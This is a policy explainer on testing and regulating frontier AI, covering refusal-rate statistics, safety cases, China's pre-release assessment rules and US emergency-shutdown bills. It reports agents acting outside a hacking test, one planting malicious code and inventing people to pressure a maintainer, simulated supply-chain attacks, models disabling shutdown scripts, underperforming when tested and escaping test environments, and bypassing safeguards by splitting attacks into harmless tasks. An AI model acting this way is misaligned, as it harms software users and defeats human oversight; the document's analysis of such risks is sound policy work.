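To test safeguards, testers put them back and try to get round them. In November the Government Accountability Office reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). This is clear evidence about the safeguards, but only an uplift study could show how much the chatbots helped.

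It is harder to know what to conclude when testers find no failures at all. Suppose a tester sends Heron 300 dangerous requests and Heron refuses every one. If Heron's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^300. For a failure rate of 1%:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A clean record would therefore be unlikely if the true failure rate were 1% or higher, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3/*n*.

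| Trials with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures this allows in a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower, or zero. Whether an assessor can afford to rule out the worst case depends on how much each attempt costs. Three million typed requests at a cent each would cost $30,000, while the same number of attempts on the replica grid, at the invented price of $300 each, would cost $900 million.

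The same arithmetic applies to the government results. Kimi K3 did not gain full control with any of 41 flaws, but if those flaws are typical, it could still succeed with up to 7% of similar ones. It succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, which implies true rates of at least 78% and 76% respectively under the conditions of the test. The test therefore can't show which of the two is more reliable.

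### Why attackers break the calculation

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the way people will use the model. If the 300 requests were ten requests sent 30 times each, and Heron always responds to the same request in the same way, the tester has only ten independent trials. The upper limit is then 26%.

Attackers cause a worse problem because they choose their attempts. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to ask Heron to attack a grid, and five of them always work. A tester who tries 300 at random has about a 17% chance of missing all five. The tester would then report a failure rate below 1%, which is correct for random requests because the true rate is 0.5%. But an attacker who finds one of the five can reuse it and post it on a forum, and the failure rate for anyone who uses it is 100%.

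It is better to hire skilled testers to search for a way past the model's refusals than to send more random requests. The testers should adapt to each refusal and report how much effort they needed. An official can compare a finding such as "four experienced testers found a bypass after nine hours" with the resources of a criminal group. If the developer then fixes the bypass, the testers need time to attack the fix, because repeating the old request only shows that it no longer works.

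Knowing how much effort it takes to bypass a model's safeguards also helps a reader judge how much protection monitoring adds. If a bypass takes 500 attempts to find and the company closes suspicious accounts after 20 attempts, an attacker needs about 25 accounts.

### Testing conduct as an agent

An agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. In August, AISI reported tests in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions clearly outside the challenge, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Zhang, 2026, *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

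AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and turned off some safeguards. Anthropic replied that the set-up did not represent any model it offers, and OpenAI said much the same. This was a fair point, because 10 runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often customers' agents misbehave. But the runs do show that the models would do such things in some circumstances, and a developer that ran similar tests would create those circumstances itself.

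AISI then used a safer method to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI asked the agent only to complete a hacking evaluation, but in 29.2% of the simulations it carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This comparison is more informative than the percentage, which depends on the scenarios AISI chose.

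Models may recognise a test or underperform on one, so assessors should treat good results as weaker evidence than bad ones.

In October, US agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA advised developers to strengthen their test environments and use independent testers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject, but developers don't have to follow it.

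### Judging the remaining risk with a safety case

After testing, an assessor has results that measure different things. A safety case organises them as evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

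Suppose Heron's developer wants to sell access only to vetted power companies and keep the weights on its own servers. Its main claim is that deploying Heron this way keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe below the legal limit. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones that an assessor can check.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only vetted customers can use Heron | Identity checks and a test with fake applicants | One fake applicant gets an account |
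| Safeguards stop most misuse | Skilled testers searched for 400 hours | A bypass that works reliably, such as splitting the attack into twenty tasks |
| Staff stop the rest in time | Drills with simulated attacks | Heron shuts down the grid in 10 minutes and staff respond in 30 |
| Nobody can steal the weights | A security audit and attempted break-ins | Testers copy the weights without setting off an alarm |

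The table shows why a developer can't apply the same safety case to a different use of a model. If the company published Heron's weights, none of the claims in its safety case would hold. The developer would need a new argument, probably that Heron is incapable of causing a catastrophe. METR relied mainly on this kind of argument in October when it agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk, but the replica grid has already disproved it for Heron.

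Safeguards can also fail together. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, 1 in 10,000 will get through both only if the failures are independent. If both miss an attack split into harmless-looking tasks, the second adds no protection against it. An assessor should ask for evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

The main danger is that a safety case becomes a sales document. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the safety case full of errors. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A law could reduce this danger by requiring the licensed verifier, or a second team, to write the strongest case against release and the developer to answer it.

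If the legal standard also weighs benefits, trials with real cyber defenders can supply some of the evidence. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes work by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre on using frontier models to defend public bodies.

### Writing the decision

A decision should identify exactly what the assessor tested and what the developer may do with it. For Heron, it might read as follows:

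The developer may offer Heron version 3.2 to vetted power companies until 30 September but may not publish the weights. Before the latest fix, Heron shut down the replica grid in 5 of 1,000 attempts (95% range 0.2% to 1.2%). After the fix, it did so in none of 1,000 (upper limit 0.3%). A new team spent 200 hours looking for another bypass and found none, but nobody tested Heron with internet access.

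An official can act on a result stated in this detail, and an outsider can criticise it. If the report said only "Heron passed its safety evaluation", a reader couldn't tell that the assessor had tested the model without internet access, or that the failure rate might still be 3 in 1,000.

The version number matters because companies keep changing their products. OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards after AISI tested it, which made the public version safer than the tested one. But a company could also relax a filter that annoyed customers, or give the model a new tool, and keep advertising the old result.

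### What a law should require

The law should include a safety margin by applying the standard to the high end of the range of plausible failure rates. If the limit on failures is 0.1%, 300 clean trials are not enough, and the developer needs about 3,000. This gives companies a reason to pay for better testing, because more evidence narrows the range. Officials should also allow a margin when they assess capability. If a model completes 28 of an attack's 32 steps, they should probably treat it as able to complete all 32, since a better harness or some human help could get it through the rest.

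A decision should also expire, say after six months, and the developer should have to retest sooner if any of these things happens:

- The developer trains the model further or replaces it with a new version.
- It weakens a safeguard or gives the model new tools, such as internet access.
- It plans to offer the model to a wider group or publish the weights. Here the retest must come first.
- Someone finds a reliable bypass, or a similar model causes a serious incident.
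- An outsider gets much better results from the model with a new harness or a larger budget.

Developers update their models constantly and can't repeat a three-month assessment every time. The law should therefore allow a short automated test for small updates and require the full assessment only when scores change by more than a set amount. Developers should always compare the new scores with those of the last version that had a full assessment. Otherwise a company could make twelve small changes in a year, each below the limit, and end up with a very different model without another full assessment.

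Finally, assessors should have to report their uncertainty. Their reports should give the number of attempts and successes, the range of plausible success rates, the time and money spent on each attempt, and which safeguards were on. They should also disclose mistakes in the set-up, as AISI did with its router. Some companies and verifiers will worry that the limitations they disclose could be used against them in court. Congress could provide that disclosing a limitation is not by itself evidence of negligence, and make it a violation to knowingly hide one.

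## How China assesses AI services before release

Since 2023, companies in China have had to assess generative AI services and file the results with the government before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024. Probably no other country has put so many AI products through an official assessment. The assessment mostly covers the content of a chatbot's answers, with very little on dangerous abilities such as hacking.

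Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch Magpie, an invented text-only chatbot that anyone in China can use in Chinese or English.

### Which services need an assessment

In 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued assessment rules for online services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as forums, live streams and chat groups. A provider must assess such a service before launch, and again if new technology significantly changes it or its number of users grows sharply. The Interim Measures of 2023 extended this duty to generative AI. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the duties in the Measures as essentially the same as those in earlier rules.

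The rules cover Magpie because the public can use it, however little computing went into training it. The Interim Measures exempt generative AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so Heron, the invented model that can shut down a power grid, would probably not need this assessment if its developer sold it only to vetted power companies. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Chinese legal experts wrote in *Science* that the country's rules also exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. They suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

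### From self-assessment to registration

Magpie's developer can do the assessment itself or pay an outside body to do it. The developer then makes two filings, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call a "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and describes how the service works. The generative AI filing goes to the CAC's provincial office, with the assessment report and supporting material such as the test questions. A company may need several filings for one model. Baidu, for example, made separate algorithm filings for the consumer and business versions of its ERNIE chatbot.

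Provincial officials review the documents and test the chatbot themselves before passing the case to the central CAC. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were asking companies' models long lists of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company had failed its first review without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt after several months.

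If the CAC accepts Magpie's filing, it gives the chatbot a number and adds it to a public list. The developer must display the number to users. In practice, this procedure works much like approval before release, although its Chinese name, *beian* (备案), suggests that a company merely notifies officials. Another company that builds an app on Magpie can usually complete a simpler registration with its provincial office.

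Supervision continues after launch. Magpie's developer must monitor what users type, employ enough people to check the quality of the answers, and reassess the model after important updates. Officials can inspect the company and ask about its training data and algorithms. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors drove stronger enforcement in 2026. Guidelines from September 2025 sort AI security incidents into four levels of severity and have companies notify regulators of significant ones.

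### The pass marks

The current national standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but this one is meant to support official filing and testing, so a company would take a large risk by ignoring it.

Before collecting training data from a source such as a website, Magpie's developer must check a sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer can't use that source. It must sample the data again after collecting it, and filter everything before training. The standard then sets these tests:

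| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 bad items |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2 bad items in every 100 |
| Answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 bad answers |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 bad answers |
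| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The 90% requirement is in the standard's main text, while the other pass marks in the table come from an appendix of reference methods.

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed types of risk. If people read 1,000 of Magpie's answers and find 900 acceptable, Magpie passes with 100 bad answers. Heron would pass easily. The assessor chooses questions that target the listed risks, so Magpie's result doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers would be bad. Even so, a 10% failure rate would be far too high for a test of catastrophic risk.

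The pass mark also applies to the whole sample, so Magpie could pass despite failing completely on a few subjects. Suppose its developer has written 2,000 test questions, 50 of them about promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. Magpie could answer all 25 badly, along with every question on three other subjects with the same number of questions, and still pass. A law on catastrophic risk would need a separate pass mark for each danger.

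The refusal test is better designed. It also includes questions that Magpie should answer, so a company can't make it look safe by having it refuse everything. These must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health, so Magpie can't avoid sensitive subjects. Other countries could copy the idea. For example, an assessor could require Heron to refuse to help attack a grid but still help a grid operator find flaws.

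Another weakness is that the developer writes the questions for its own assessment. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require different questions for the final assessment, so the developer could train Magpie on the test itself. The developer must update its questions at least once a month, which helps a little. Official testing is a further check if the officials use their own questions.

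### What the questions cover

The developer needs at least 2,000 questions about generated content. The standard sets a minimum number for each type of risk:

| Subject | Types of risk | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
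| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| Ability to hack, help make weapons or escape human control | 0 | 0 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and three quarters of them concern core values or discrimination. The developer can choose the subjects of the other 870.

A question about building a bomb could count under terrorism or harm to people's health, so the test may catch some dangerous answers. But it doesn't measure Magpie's capabilities, because the assessor doesn't give Magpie tools or a simulated network to attack. The standard also requires the developer to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to guard against malicious inputs. These checks mainly protect the model from attackers and do less to prevent it from harming society.

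### Dangerous capabilities in newer guidance

Chinese guidance has covered loss of control over AI since September 2024, when TC260, the committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee could not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

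TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It added a principle of preventing loss of control and described a sudden leap in AI's intelligence as one way control might be lost. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version. Both versions mentioned AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 contained more than 30 practical measures for the stages from development to use, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

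TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the government released on 14 September, treats loss of control as less hypothetical. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately did worse after noticing they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles what OpenAI disclosed in July. TC260 lists this behaviour among the technical risks of today's models. It separately warns that agents may start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal, and that AI is beginning to improve itself at a speed people may be unable to predict or control.

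TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. China's registration test is particularly exposed to this problem because it relies on a model's answers to questions.

Four days before the release of version 3.0, AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of combining it with biology. Until recently, Chinese policymakers had worried more about immediate harms such as deepfakes and dangers to children. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* attributes the change to the hacking ability of the best models. For example, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a self-spreading program that could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat.

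These warnings have not yet changed what Magpie must do to pass. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that version 3.0 is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark in July that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements by a model).

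Rules for agents are further along. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. TC260 has also proposed eight standards on agent safety and wants to prioritise six of them over the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The proposed standards cover agent testing, among other subjects, so a future version of Magpie that could operate a computer might face a harder assessment.

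China has also started to regulate research before there is a product to register. Measures that ten government bodies issued in April require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. These reviews could cover a model like Heron while it was still in the laboratory, but much will depend on the review standards, which two state-backed institutes are still planning.

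### Article 20 and the planned AI Law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, develop training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translation accompanying Zou, 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*).

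Article 20 gives Magpie's developer no new duty. It doesn't specify which models need an assessment, who should do it, what standard applies or what happens if a model fails. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China treats it mainly as a policy signal. Zou, a law professor, gives it more weight because it puts principles from earlier regulations into a statute. Both readings are reasonable. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for writing rules on AI risk, but companies have nothing to comply with until those rules are written.

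In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in a magazine published by the CAC for China to quickly establish a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and that AI was making it easier to find software flaws and write malicious programs. He also described AI-generated rumours as a threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A system built on his priorities would therefore probably test for both hacking and political content.

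A comprehensive AI law could settle what Article 20 leaves open, but China doesn't have one. China regulates each technology separately, which lets officials respond more quickly to new developments, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University published the third expert proposal for a general law. It is 13 pages long and would leave most details to later regulations. State media published two articles that month opposing a general law on the grounds that conditions "are not ripe" and that the law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

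The government has since shown more interest in broader AI legislation. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into it. In November officials described plans for a law covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards that would apply from development to deployment. They gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports. The registration system now misses powerful models that companies never offer to the public, but standards that applied during development could cover them.

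### Scale, cost and official discretion

China has shown that a government can require an assessment before release without stopping companies from launching hundreds of products. It also publishes its pass marks, so Magpie's developer can find out what the test involves before spending money on a launch. The United States, by contrast, keeps its hacking benchmark classified.

The system can handle so many services partly because each test takes little work. For Magpie, people must read at least 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At two minutes each, that takes about 187 hours, or less than five weeks for one person. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing all 302 registered services would take more than 160 person-years. A government that wanted to test for dangerous capabilities could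 use a quick test for every public chatbot and reserve the long assessment for the few models most likely to be dangerous.

Companies face larger costs outside the test. They have to filter all their training data, and maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords that they update every week. These costs are harder for a start-up to bear than for Baidu, Alibaba or Huawei, which all helped draft the standard. CSET, which translated the standard, questions whether officials can enforce its stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

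The procedure harms the public most, because the government also uses it to control political speech. One of the listed risks is harming the national image, which could describe almost any criticism of the government. A foreign legislature could copy the filing, the sampling and the repeat assessments without the political categories, but it would have to limit by statute what officials may test for. Otherwise a later government could add political questions without passing a new law.

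Broad categories also give officials wide discretion over individual companies. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision on Magpie's generative AI filing, so an official could delay it to help a local competitor, and the developer would struggle to prove it. The developer could challenge the decision in court, but it would need the same regulator's goodwill for its next product. The Hangzhou company that failed without a clear explanation would not have had to guess what to fix if the regulator had been required to give written reasons.

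## Restricting a model and penalising breaches

A statute should give officials several powers of differing severity, so that they can match their response to the danger an assessment finds in a model. If they can only ban the model, they will probably ignore small flaws and hesitate too long over large ones. More severe powers should require stronger evidence, because using them by mistake does more harm to the developer and its customers.

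| Power | Evidence officials should need | What it could do about Heron | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | A specific reason to ask, such as an incident or a credible tip | Show whether engineers already knew about the attack on the replica grid | The developer can answer slowly or incompletely |
| Correction order | A documented flaw that the developer can fix | Make the developer block attacks split into small tasks | Heron stays in use in the meantime |
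| Limits on users or functions | Test results that tie the danger to those users or functions | Keep Heron off live control networks | The developer must be able to tell users or tasks apart |
| Delayed release | An unfinished test or an unexplained bad result | Give testers another 30 days | It does nothing about a model already on sale |
| Suspension of deployment | A written finding that serious harm could come soon and that milder limits would not prevent it | Stop customers from using Heron | People who use Heron for defence lose it too |
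| Suspension of internal use | Evidence of danger inside the company, such as an escape | Stop the developer's own staff and agents from running Heron | Officials need logs or inspectors to check |
| Suspension of training | Evidence that more training would create a danger the developer can't contain | Stop Heron's successor from becoming more capable | Competitors can keep training |

### How the powers work in practice

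The power to demand information helps when officials suspect a problem but can't prove it. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FTC did not need a new AI law to do this. But the subpoenas came about twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, so this power is better suited to finding out what happened than to stopping it.

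Correction orders may be the most useful power, because most flaws can be fixed and a fix leaves customers with a working product. The July FRONTIER Act deals with correction only indirectly, through verifiers' recommendations and rules that the Under Secretary would write later. An emergency order must also describe any corrective action that would end the danger. The bill does not explicitly let any official order a fix before an emergency, so Congress should add that power, with a deadline for the fix and a retest.

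Limiting a model's users or functions does less damage than suspending it entirely, but only if the developer can apply the limit. The June export order restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models cut off all users because the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Before imposing a limit, officials should ask the developer how it would apply the limit and how long that would take.

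A delay should have a fixed end date and a stated purpose, such as finishing a particular test. Otherwise it becomes a ban imposed without the evidence that a ban should require.

Suspending deployment works for a model on the developer's own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can also cause accidents. If power companies rely on Heron to spot faults, switching it off suddenly could let faults go unnoticed, so an order should allow time for a safe handover unless leaving the model running is more dangerous than the disruption.

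Developers can halt training. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. A developer can save a partly trained model and resume later, so the main losses are delay and idle equipment. At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, ten thousand idle chips would cost $720,000 a day, less whatever the developer earned by using them for something else.

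OpenAI's pause was voluntary, and some states want the power to compel one. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. In November, California published recommendations for powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The governor-elect has said he will work on the recommendations with the legislature from January, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

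### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has the most detailed emergency power of the American proposals. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could be total or limited to certain users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Secretary could prohibit connecting Heron to live power equipment until its developer installs a particular safeguard.

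The procedure has these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix it promptly afterwards.
2. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. It must state the restrictions, the timetable for complying and the conditions for lifting them.
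3. The developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order, prove that "adequate evidence" supports it, and decide within 30 days of the application.
4. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. It lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
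6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

The Secretary must send every order to four congressional committees within three days and report to them at least twice a year on the use of the power. A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

The calendar below shows the slowest course Heron's case could take, assuming that the Secretary acts on the day the referral arrives and that the danger leaves no time for notice.

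| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier determines that Heron fails the risk-benefit test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The verifier's 72 hours end. It refers the case, and the Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 6 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 13 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 43 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer waited until day 13 |
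| 48 | The provisional order lapses, and a final order takes over |
| 138 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, so in this case there are only five days to turn the hearing decision into a final order. An early hearing also shortens the suspension. If the Secretary decides on day 20, the provisional order lapses on day 27. A Secretary who misses the deadline can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. These rules make it hard to keep a model off the market by repeating provisional orders, but a department with a good case could also lose it by missing the deadline by a day.

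The developer has to wait a long time for a judge, because no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except for certain constitutional claims. If Heron's developer sues on day 48, the court has another 10 days to set a schedule, and Heron stays suspended unless the judge decides otherwise. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that is fairly easy for the government to meet.

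If the Secretary never issues a final order, the developer may never get ordinary court review. An official could suspend a model for 45 days, ruin its launch and then let the order lapse. The exception for constitutional claims might not help, because it covers challenges to the emergency section itself and to the Secretary's "structure or authority". It may not cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its politics. Congress could fix this by allowing developers to challenge any provisional order, including one that has lapsed. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might learn of one only from the company or Congress.

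### When a risk counts as imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk. On a literal reading, Heron would therefore qualify as soon as it posed a material risk, even if nobody expected an attack for years. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning instead, but companies and officials should not have to wait for a lawsuit to know which meaning applies.

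*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes nearly the opposite complaint: the bill lets officials see a lot but act only on large events. The complaint is right about the size of the harm. Suppose Heron could kill at most 30 people and cause at most $800 million of damage in one incident. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, however likely the incident was, because both figures are below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. A correction order with a lower threshold would fill this gap.

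Bureau of AI objects that the emergency proposals rely on judgments instead of defined evidence. The objection is a good one, because an official who has to decide overnight can recognise an event more easily than estimate a probability. Congress could list events that normally justify a provisional order, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, a model's escape onto outside systems, or a way around a model's safeguards that testers repeatedly use to shut down essential equipment. It should also let officials act on other evidence, since nobody can list every danger in advance.

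### How the rival drafts differ

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Fixed time limits, with court review after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Developers must be able to shut their models down |
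| Senate draft, September | The government, with details unsettled | When it judges certain models unsafe | A duty of care, and a right to challenge a block in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft, October | The government, after persuading a court | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or very large damage | A court showing comes first |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Federal officials | A "serious and immediate danger" | States can adopt stronger protections |

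The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, because a shutdown order achieves nothing if the developer can't carry it out. The other proposals mostly assume that developers can. Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so its reach would remain unclear until the agency finished its rules.

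Besides documenting a shutdown switch, developers should have to practise using it, measure how long a shutdown takes and find out which customers' systems would fail. Even a tested switch controls only the copies on the developer's own computers, so it would not stop a stolen copy.

Stan, relaying a Reuters report, writes that the Senate draft would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the final law attached penalties to that duty, officials could act against a careless company before its model became an immediate danger. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

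Anthropic's draft would restrict the government most. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment, which leaves even more room for delay than the FRONTIER Act's deadline for verifiers.

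Critics said the draft would let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures. Setting a threshold amounts to accepting smaller disasters if the emergency power is the only one officials have, but not if other laws deal with those disasters.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority", the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced. By early December the bill had gone from an outline to a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revision would also add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. Covering near misses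 could be valuable, since they are often the best chance to correct a flaw before it causes harm, but penalising the near miss itself gives a company a reason to hide it. It would be safer to penalise carelessness and failure to report instead.

A new Congress will probably have to choose among these proposals. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so at least four Republicans would have to agree. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

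### Acting late and acting wrongly

Whether a suspension is worthwhile depends on how soon the harm might come. In the invented figures used earlier, Heron provides $20 billion of benefits a year and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. At a yearly risk of 1%, suspending it for 45 days would do more harm than good, because it would give up about $2.5 billion of benefits to avoid an expected loss of about $1.2 billion.

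Now suppose someone posts the sequence of twenty tasks online and the risk rises to 1% a week. The expected loss from waiting one week would be $10 billion, while the benefits of keeping Heron available for that week would be less than $400 million. Officials should suspend Heron immediately unless a narrower order would work. Keeping it off live control networks, for example, might remove most of the danger and preserve most of the benefits.

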